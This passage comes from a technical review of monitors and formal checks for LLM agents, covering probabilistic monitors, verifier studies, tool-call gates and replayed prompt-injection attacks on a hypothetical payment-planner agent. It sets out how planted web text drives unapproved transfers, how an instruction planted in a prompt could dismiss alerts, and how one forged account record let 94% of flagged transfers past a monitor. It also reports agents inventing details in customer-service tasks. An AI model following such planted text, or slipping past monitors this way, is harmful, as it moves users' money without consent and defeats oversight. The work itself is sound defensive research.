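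Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, calculate an upper bound on the risk that holds however the events are related. In their example, an agent tries to send text based on two messages to an outside service. A classifier gives a 45% chance that one message refers to a protected company and a 25% chance that the other does. A monitor that ignores any probability below 50% would let the text through. If the messages are independent, the chance that at least one refers to the company is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59%. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 45% to 70%. A monitor that uses the highest value never underestimates the risk, but it will sometimes block text whose actual risk was below the permitted limit.

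This method doesn't cover an attacker who can change the probabilities. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that the attacker may know how often each tool fails but can't change it, either because the tool reads only trusted inputs or because it resists manipulation. That assumption would be hard to defend for the planner, whose model reads the attacker's page.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the attacker tries many wordings on their own copy of the planner. The average wording causes an unapproved transfer in 3% of runs, but the most effective one does so in 30%. If the planner reads the most effective wording in ten runs, the chance of at least one unapproved transfer is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An analyst who measured only the average would predict about 26%.

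A Markov decision process can include this attacker by making the wording a choice, so that Pmax reflects the most effective wording. But the analyst has to estimate how well each wording works and can't include wordings they haven't thought of.

### ProbGuard

Nobody knows the real probabilities for an agent in advance, so researchers have tried to learn them from its runs. *ProbGuard* (2025), first titled *Pro2Guard* (2025), describes a monitor that learns a Markov chain before deployment and uses it to predict breaches. One of its examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The method has four steps:

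1. Take the yes-or-no facts in the rule: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Each combination of answers is an abstract state.
2. Run the agent, record its traces, and count how often each abstract state follows each other one.
3. Turn the counts into probabilities.
4. In live use, find the probability of staying safe from the current state, and intervene if it falls below a threshold θ (theta).

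For step 3, the usual formula is (n(s, t) + 1) / (n(s) + k). Here n(s, t) is the number of times t followed s, n(s) is the number of times anything followed s, and k is the number of states that could follow s. Adding 1 keeps a possible transition from getting a probability of zero just because it never occurred in the traces.

If the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, the chain might give an 86% chance of staying safe. This is below θ = 0.9, so ProbGuard adds an alert to the agent's prompt. The alert contains the rule, the current state and the evidence for the prediction. The agent can ignore it. ProbGuard can also stop the run or ask a person.

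#### The driving test

The driving tests used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control code. Apollo contains no language model, so the tests are evidence about the prediction method, not about language-model agents. The researchers took seven scenarios from a tool that generates traffic violations and learned a chain for each from 30 traces. They measured how long before the violation the first warning came. They measured false alarms on separate runs in which nothing went wrong.

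| θ | Shortest and longest average warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s and 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s and 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s and 38.66 s | 100% |

The published claim of up to 15.84 seconds' warning without false alarms is correct, but 15.84 seconds is the best result from the seven scenarios. In the worst scenario, the warning came 0.01 seconds ahead, while the monitor needed about 0.1 seconds for each check.

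The best result may also be partly due to the test design. The rule in that test gives the car 10 seconds to stop for a yellow light, so the warning apparently came before the rule applied, and it came at the same moment under all three thresholds. The chain may have learned only that this scenario usually ends in a violation.

A threshold of 0.3 would also be far too low for the planner. The monitor would warn only when a breach was more than 70% likely. In the invented chain, the planner has a 70% chance of staying safe even after planted text has taken hold, so it could lose the money without any warning.

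#### The household test

The household agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and did tasks from the SafeAgentBench test suite. The researchers again used 30 traces for each task.

| Response | θ | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Alert in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Stop the run | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
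| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the run | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |

Alerts reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, from 40.63% to 14.07%. They worked much better than stopping the run at θ = 0.3, which completed about as many tasks but had twice as much unsafe behaviour. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completion rates add up to 100%, which suggests each run counted as either unsafe or completed. If so, about 38% of the runs with alerts ended with neither unsafe behaviour nor a completed task.

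Dantas and colleagues point out that the 65.37% figure comes from a single study of household agents. The test also had no attacker. An alert is text in a prompt, so an attacker could plant an instruction to disregard it.

### AgentGuard

ProbGuard's chain stays fixed once the agent is in use. Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, instead proposes to learn a Markov decision process while the agent runs. The system has four components:

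- a trace monitor, which turns the agent's model calls and tool results into transitions between states;
- a learner, which counts the transitions and updates the probabilities;
- the model checker Storm, which checks PCTL formulas on the updated model;
- a dashboard, which shows the results and can raise an alert or trigger a response.

Koohestani's example is RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs. Its states include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug", and its actions are tool calls. In the learned model, the agent might search the code 75% of the time after forming a hypothesis and look for similar API calls 25% of the time. Storm can then calculate the chance of a successful fix, the expected number of cycles, or the chance that the agent never writes a fix. A very high expected number of cycles suggests that the agent is stuck in a loop, and the operator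 could end the run.

AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no measurements of how well it predicts failures. It does its calculations in a background thread, so an agent could send a bank transfer before the check finishes. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a review of ways to validate agents, lists it among tools for local monitoring and containment, and finds that most such work isn't connected to requirements, simulation or audit records.

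Developers have to define AgentGuard's states by hand. In *TriCEGAR*, Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues (2026) replace this step with a decision tree that groups situations by which tool the agent is likely to call next. They tested it on artificial traces of an agent that reads and writes files, 1,000 of them normal and 1,000 with inserted anomalies. It detected traces with unusual lengths or ratios of reads to writes, but the ratio check raised many false alarms. They have not yet built the step that would refine the states to reduce false alarms.

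They also suggest a warning when Pmin[F failure] passes a threshold. This is reasonable for an agent that wastes time, but a security limit should use Pmax. Pmin is the chance of failure if the agent makes the best possible choices, and an agent under an attacker's influence won't make them. In the example with two news sources, Pmin is 0.6%, so a 1% threshold would not trigger a warning even though the planner might be using the open web.

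### What the learned numbers assume

A learned probability is only an estimate, and it takes many runs to confirm that a risk is small. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a standard statistical method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, to put an upper bound on a tool's failure rate. If N independent trials contain no failures, the bound at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/N). For 100 runs without a failure, the bound is about 3%, which is too high to show that the planner meets a limit of 1%. Showing that would take 299 runs without a failure, and a limit of 0.01% would take about 30,000.

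*ProbGuard* uses 30 traces per task and acknowledges that this is far too few for a guarantee. It calculates that the household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces for its strongest guarantee. Even then, the estimate could be wrong by ten percentage points, so it can't be used to check a 1% limit.

An analyst can show the uncertainty by giving probabilities as ranges instead of single numbers, and PRISM supports this. If planted text influences the planner in 5–15% of runs and leads to an unapproved transfer in 20–40% of those, the chance of an unapproved transfer is between 1% and 6% per run.

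When the operator updates the language model, the old traces come from a different agent, and the count should start again. A system that keeps learning will adjust eventually, but may do so slowly if it simply adds new counts to old ones. Suppose 1,000 runs contained 30 unapproved transfers, and an update then raises the rate to 20%. If the next 50 runs contain 10 more, the combined estimate is 40 out of 1,050, or 3.8%.

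An attacker causes a different problem, because traces from before the attack may contain no unapproved transfers. Koohestani and colleagues treat transitions that never occurred as absent, so their method would predict zero risk. Adding 1 to each count, as ProbGuard usually does, gives a small positive risk, but its size depends on the number of traces, not on what the attacker can do. The attacker can also change the page at any time, so the agent's behaviour may shift without any update.

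The abstraction also has to keep whatever affects the risk. If the chain records that the planner is about to make a transfer but not whether the user has approved it, runs A and B pass through the same state and get the same average risk. Adding the approval monitor's state (armed or unarmed) would separate them. Collecting more traces would not, and the guarantees in *ProbGuard* don't cover this kind of error.

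Learning the abstraction automatically doesn't necessarily solve this. In run D, where the user approved the broker but the attacker received the money, the next tool call is a transfer, just as in run A. A tree that groups situations by the next call can therefore put both in the same state. An update that adds tools or changes what the agent stores in memory can make the abstraction worse, and Koohestani and colleagues note that developers must then revise any states they defined by hand. An attacker can also look for a route through states that the chain rates as safe. A low predicted risk therefore doesn't justify switching off the monitor that checks each transfer for a matching approval.

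## Testing whether the specifications protect a system

Even if a monitor enforces its formulas perfectly, the user can still lose money in a way the formulas don't cover. To test whether a specification protects the planner, a reviewer has to attack the whole system and judge each run by the threat model instead of the formulas. Someone who didn't write the formulas should judge the runs, since an author who overlooked a risk when writing them will probably overlook it in the results too.

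### What a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should ask for six results:

- coverage: the share of listed threats that have a rule, counting a rule only if the log records the events it needs;
- breaches caught: of the runs in which an agent attempts a breach, the share in which the monitor stops it;
- false alarms: of the runs with no attempted breach, the share in which the monitor blocks something;
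- safe success rate: of all runs, the share in which the agent completes the task without any breach;
- delay: the time that the checks and their consequences add to a run;
- results against an informed attacker: the same measures when the attacker has read the specification.

The safe success rate (SSR) is the most informative single figure. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, define it for n runs as:

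SSR = (1/n) Σᵢ successᵢ · (1 − breachᵢ)

Here successᵢ is 1 if run i completed the task, and breachᵢ is 1 if the run contained a breach. Each is 0 otherwise. An agent scores zero if it refuses every task or completes every task by breaking a rule.

### The measures on ten runs

Suppose the operator lists five threats to the planner: an unapproved payment, a payment to the wrong payee, a repeated payment, an approval obtained by deception, and disclosure of the user's balance. The monitor allows only one transfer per approval, and only to the approved payee. This covers the first three threats, so coverage is 60%. The table shows ten invented test runs with the monitor on. The extra time includes the check and whatever the agent did after a block.

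| Run | What happened | Blocked? | Task completed? | Breach? | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Ordinary investments | No | Yes | No | 0.1 s each |
| 4 | The user approves two payments to one broker, and the monitor wrongly blocks the second | Yes | No | No | 12 s |
| 5 | A confirmation gets lost, and the agent tries to pay again | Yes | Yes | No | 4 s |
| 6 | After reading planted text, the agent tries to pay without approval, then asks for approval and pays the broker | Yes | Yes | No | 15 s |
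| 7 | After reading planted text, the agent keeps trying to pay the wrong payee | Yes | No | No | 40 s |
| 8 | After reading planted text, the agent tries to pay without approval, then gives up | Yes | No | No | 10 s |
| 9 | Planted text misleads the user into approving the attacker's account | No | No | Yes | 0.1 s |
| 10 | After reading planted text, the host agent reveals the user's balance, then invests correctly | No | Yes | Yes | 0.1 s |

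An agent attempted a breach in runs 5 to 8, and a breach occurred in runs 9 and 10, so the monitor caught four of six (67%). It raised a false alarm in one of the other four runs (25%). The planner completed the task in six runs, but run 10 included a breach, so the safe success rate is 50%. The average delay was about 8 seconds, nearly all of it from what agents did after a block.

Without the monitor, the planner would have succeeded in run 4, paid the broker twice in run 5, and paid the attacker in runs 6 to 8. It would still have completed six tasks, but only four of them safely. A reviewer who looked only at the plain success rate would see 60% in both cases and conclude that the monitor made no difference.

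The attacker might then read the specification and repeat runs 6 to 10. Knowing that the monitor accepts any payee the user has approved, they would try to mislead the user in every attack. If four of the five attacks succeed and the user declines the other payment, breaches rise from two to four and the safe success rate falls to 40%. The formulas are the same in both tests, so the reviewer can learn little about an informed attacker from a test against an uninformed one.

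No single measure is enough to choose between systems. Dantas and colleagues suggest setting a minimum coverage and a maximum delay, then choosing the system with the highest safe success rate among those that meet both limits. Their definition of coverage is broader, since it counts every property the specification language could express, even if nobody has written a rule for it. They found no study that reports all three measures consistently enough on the same tasks to apply this method.

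### The verifier-tax study

A test by Sah, Sah and colleagues shows how much the number of blocked calls can differ from the number of safely completed tasks. They used two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, as customer-service agents on τ-bench, the test suite that Agent-C's developers also used. Each model attempted every airline and retail task three times under each of three designs, for a total of 2,970 runs.

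With no verifier, the model's calls went straight to the tools. With a general verifier, the model wrote a plan and proposed a call, and then the same model, given a different prompt, accepted or rejected the call. A policy verifier also had the company's rules in its prompt. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposed call went through anyway. A separate script then searched each run for violations such as changing records before checking the customer's identity, taking an irreversible step without the customer's consent, and using made-up details.

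| Model and tasks | Success, no verifier | Success, policy verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, general verifier | Safe success, policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 4.4% | 2.9% |

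Sah and colleagues report that the verifier stopped up to 94.1% of non-compliant calls, with the highest rate for GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks. Yet safe success stayed below 5% in all but one of the eight settings with a verifier. Nearly every task that GPT-OSS-20B completed still involved at least one unsafe step that the verifier let through.

The figures don't support Dantas and colleagues' description of this result as "Enforcement reduces SSR". Safe success was already between 0% and 2.6% without a verifier, and adding one never lowered it. Blocking also had little effect on plain success. Runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither.

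The "tax" was mainly in tokens, since the designs with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many. Dantas and colleagues write that blocked agents kept looking for other unsafe routes. Sah and colleagues report that after nearly 85% of interventions, the agent got stuck in a loop or stalled. In a separate test on the retail tasks, doubling the limit from 15 to 30 turns raised success only from 3.2% to 5.2%, and raising it as far as 80 turns brought no further gain.

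The 94.1% is hard to reconcile with the audit, which found made-up details in 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs across the three designs. The mismatch probably arises because the verifier was instructed to approve every search for a customer record, while the audit counted a search with invented details as a violation. A verifier that followed its instructions would therefore have passed one of the most common faults. A reviewer who sees a high blocking rate should check whether it uses the same definition of a breach as the safe success rate.

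### Checks that raised task success

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) checked tool calls with ordinary code instead of a language model. They tested this approach on the airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The tools in these tasks carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids. Without the checks, 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures were silent, meaning the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

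Their four checks, which they call gates, run before a call can change the database:

- the cancellation gate blocks cancellations that the policy doesn't allow;
- the baggage gate blocks baggage changes that break the airline's rules;
- the passenger gate blocks changes to the number of passengers;
- the read-first gate blocks changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session.

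A gate reads the database and the proposed call, then allows the call or returns a reason for blocking it. With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. In a second test with 750 runs, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked a call, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%.

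Reddy and colleagues compared blocked calls with the correct solutions and found that all 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were right, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42. The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate.

In temporal logic, the cancellation gate is G(cancel(b) → eligible(b)), which depends only on the current state of booking b. The read-first gate is G(change(r) → O read(r)), which requires the agent to read r before changing it. Of the read-first gate's 90 blocks, 70 were correct, but the agent did slightly better without the gate. The experiment is therefore good evidence for exact checks at the moment of action, but much weaker evidence for rules about earlier actions.

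GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. This test had only 250 runs per condition and nobody repeated it, so the true gain could plausibly be from 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. Reddy and colleagues also used the same tasks throughout and didn't compare the gates with a more forceful prompt.

In a retail test where the tools already enforced most of the rules, the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. Much of the difference came from a bug that made a gate block corrected requests the tool would have accepted.

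### Why the two results differ

The two studies measured success differently. Reddy and colleagues counted a run as successful if the final database was correct, even if the agent had broken the policy along the way, so their results don't show how many of the additional successes were safe. But the different measures don't explain the whole difference in results, because the policy verifier in the other study changed the plain success rate by only −3.4 to +0.6 percentage points.

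A violation also had different consequences in the two tests. A forbidden cancellation leaves the airline's database wrong, so the task fails. If a gate blocks the cancellation, the agent has another chance to succeed. In Sah and colleagues' retail tasks, an agent could use made-up details and still reach the correct final state. If a gate blocked that violation, the agent would succeed only if it could complete the task without making up details.

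Finally, the checks relied on different information. The cancellation gate looked up the booking, so a customer couldn't influence it by giving a false booking date. The verifier was the same model as the agent and mostly judged text, so it was more likely to make the same mistakes as the agent.

This comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the models and task sets also differed, but both studies show that an agent may fail to recover from a correct block. In one of Reddy and colleagues' tasks, a gate fired repeatedly and the agent failed all five attempts. So for the planner, a reviewer should ask for the safe success rate among blocked runs as well as among all runs. In the ten invented runs, the rate among blocked runs is two out of five.

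### Replaying recorded attacks

Testing a live agent is expensive, and its behaviour varies between runs. Kekatos and colleagues avoided both problems by replaying recorded runs through MonPoly, an established monitor for metric first-order temporal logic. They used 6,899 AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o and 483 attack chains from STAC, in which every call before the last looks harmless. Their five rules require approval before actions such as deletions, payments and messages to outsiders.

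The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains, close to the 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks they flagged. Three other monitors, one with a machine-checked algorithm, flagged the same number of STAC chains, so a software bug is unlikely to explain the result. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, an alarm came before the harmful call, early enough to prevent it. But some of these early alarms may have concerned legitimate actions, because the same rules also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. With only 123 harmless runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 22% and 38%.

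A false-alarm rate this high rules out automatic blocking, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend using these rules only to select runs for human review. A more specific rule did better. For AgentDojo's banking tasks, it flagged a transfer only if the payee had never appeared in the user's account data:

G(transfer(p) → O known(p))

The new rule reduced false alarms from 44% to 24% of harmless runs compared with a rule that flagged every transfer without an approval, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 harmless banking runs for GPT-4o, but false alarms also fell across other models. Among 700 harmless runs, the new rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

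#### An attack on the record

The improved rule depends on `known(p)`, which an attacker may be able to influence. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged run, a fake account record naming the attacker's payee. The monitor then accepted 94% of the banking transfers it had previously flagged. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99% of cases. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing an attacker who knows the specification.

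They fixed the rule by trusting a payee only if it came from the answer to a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines got past the new version, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The two versions gave identical results on ordinary runs, so a test without an attacker would not have shown which one was safe.

The fix would not be enough for the planner, because a genuine lookup returns the attacker's web page. As with the grounding rule, the analyst must also specify which sources count. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that their fix doesn't cover an attacker who can forge a lookup or compromise the tool that answers it.

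No agent ran during the test, so the test also can't show what an agent would do after being blocked. It measures detection and false alarms, but not whether an agent would complete its task safely.

### What trustworthy event records require

A formula is only as reliable as the events it is checked against. Kekatos and colleagues propose giving every event twelve fields. The table shows what these fields could contain for one of the planner's transfers.

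| Fields | Example | What they make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | 10:42:07 on 7 October | Approvals that expire |
| Actor, tool and action | Transaction agent, bank API, transfer | Limits on what each agent may do |
| Object and recipient | $1,000, the broker's account | Matching the payment to what the user approved |
| Source and trust domain | Broker directory, trusted | Rejecting account numbers from web pages |
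| Approval number and session number | Approval 17, session 4 | One payment per approval, and no use of old approvals |
| State before and after | Balance of $5,000, then $4,000 | Finding out whether a payment went through |

Whoever writes a field can falsify it, so filling in the fields isn't enough. If the data agent could set the trust domain, the attacker's agent would mark its own report as trusted. Ordinary code outside the agents should therefore assign the source and trust domain, as the code behind the approval button does when it records approvals. The agents should also have no permission to edit or delete entries. Even then, an account number correctly recorded as coming from the directory can be wrong because the directory is wrong.

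The names of events need checking too. An early version of Kekatos and colleagues' software treated any tool with "ack" (short for "acknowledge") in its name as an approval. The rule also matched "slack", so the software counted inviting someone to a Slack workspace as the user's permission for everything that followed. Correcting this error and a similar one raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%.

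Some test suites lack the events needed to test approval rules. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and can't approve a proposed action later. STAC allows several user messages, but only 0.6% of its chains contain an approval before the harmful step. By contrast, Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded τ-bench runs and found that the user gave permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of them. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so they couldn't measure attack detection there. A test suite that combined τ-bench's conversations with AgentDojo's attacks would be much better for evaluating approval rules.

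### How far researchers have tested the threats

Threat lists usually include threats that no one has demonstrated. Baek and colleagues compared the threats described in the 66 studies they examined with the experiments in the 22 that attacked working agents and published code, prompts or data. Most experiments manipulated an agent's instructions and reasoning, memory or tools, and most used a single agent. Fewer covered attacks on the relationship between an agent and its user, complex groups of agents, or harm that develops over a long period.

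Run B's route from planted text to an unapproved tool call resembles attacks that researchers have demonstrated many times. Run E depends on misleading a person, and every attack on the planner has to pass through several agents. An operator who ranked threats to the planner by the number of published demonstrations would probably put run E too low.

The 22 studies also rarely tested a defence against attackers who adapted to it, so many reported gains may shrink once attackers know how the defence works. Baek and colleagues also looked at 11 benchmarks, but ten of them came with studies already in their set and add little independent evidence. They caution that published code doesn't mean anyone has reproduced the result, and that their findings describe only the selected studies. Researchers may have tested other threats without publishing their materials.

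### How strong the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues graded nine main claims in their survey of 38 studies. They used GRADE, a scale from medical research with four levels: High, Moderate, Low and Very Low. Each claim started at High and dropped one level for each of these problems it had: weak methods, conflicting results, narrow test conditions and too little data.

Seven of the nine claims ended with a rating of Very Low. They include the claims that runtime enforcement can achieve 100% conformance in closed domains, that probabilistic monitors can give early warnings, and that static checks can find faults in workflows within a second. The verifier-tax claim lost three levels because it rests on one study, which used one test suite and gave no confidence intervals, although it did give standard errors for its success rates. A Very Low rating means that larger studies would probably produce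 substantially different figures, not that the claim is false.

The other two claims were rated Moderate. The first is the figure of over 90% for language models' temporal formulas, which measures only syntax. The second is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on Agent-SafetyBench. The benchmark dates from December 2024, so this result covers much older models than those in use in October 2026.

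The survey also has weaknesses. One person did the main screening, nobody registered the plan in advance, and the records of individual decisions no longer exist. In September 2026, three of its authors repeated the search. It returned 37 records, only 13 of which were among the original 38 studies. The three screeners agreed well (kappa = 0.81), but they unanimously rejected three of those 13 and unanimously accepted 11 records that the survey had left out. Ten of the 11 had been available before the original search.

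The grades may also be too high. GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low, while Dantas and colleagues started every claim at High because benchmarks have fixed tasks and automatic scoring. They advise readers who prefer the stricter rule to lower each grade by one level, which would leave no claim above Low. The survey is a reasonable guide to how little anyone has replicated, but an operator should check the original study before relying on any figure.

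### The case for formal specification

A formula gives the same verdict on the same trace every time, and text on a web page can't create an exception to it. An analyst can test it on invented runs before anyone loses money and keep it when the operator replaces the language model. A prompt offers none of these guarantees. The benefit is large compared with the work for a payment, because a mistake may be impossible to reverse and the rule fits on one line. Exact rules need not make an agent less useful, since several of the monitors described earlier raised task success by helping the agent find a permitted alternative.

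The main objection is that much of this argument supports exact checks in general, and a short Python function is also exact. The most effective gate in Reddy and colleagues' test was such a function, and it used no history. Kekatos and colleagues accept that ordinary code could also implement their payee rule. Temporal logic adds a fixed meaning that different tools share, so the same rule can be used in a model checker before deployment and in a monitor afterwards. This helps when rules depend on long histories or several systems have to follow them, but well-tested code may be enough for one approval check in one product.

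### The case against it

A formula can't settle the hardest questions, such as whether the user understood what they approved, whether an account record is genuine, or what a message means. About 29% of the STAC cases involve harmful text or misplaced trust in a tool's result, which rules about the order of calls can't assess directly. On R-Judge, a collection of agent records in which the harm often lies in the content, Kekatos and colleagues' rules flagged 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones, so an alarm was only weak evidence that a record was unsafe. A rule may also be mistranslated, or the model may omit the relevant fault, so an exact verdict may give the operator more confidence than the evidence justifies. An informed attacker will also look for behaviour that the formulas don't cover.

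But most of these problems also affect the alternatives. A language model acting as judge reads the same false account record and may also follow instructions planted there. When a formula misses an attack, a reviewer can work out whether the rule was wrong, an event was missing or an entry was false. Kekatos and colleagues could repair their payee rule because they could identify which condition had failed.

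The objection is strongest when formal rules are the only defence, or when they have to define vague concepts such as good advice. It is much weaker when the rules cover only a few irreversible actions and the operator controls both the tool and the record. In the planner, formal rules suit payments and access to the user's balance, but judging whether a recommended broker is good needs another method.
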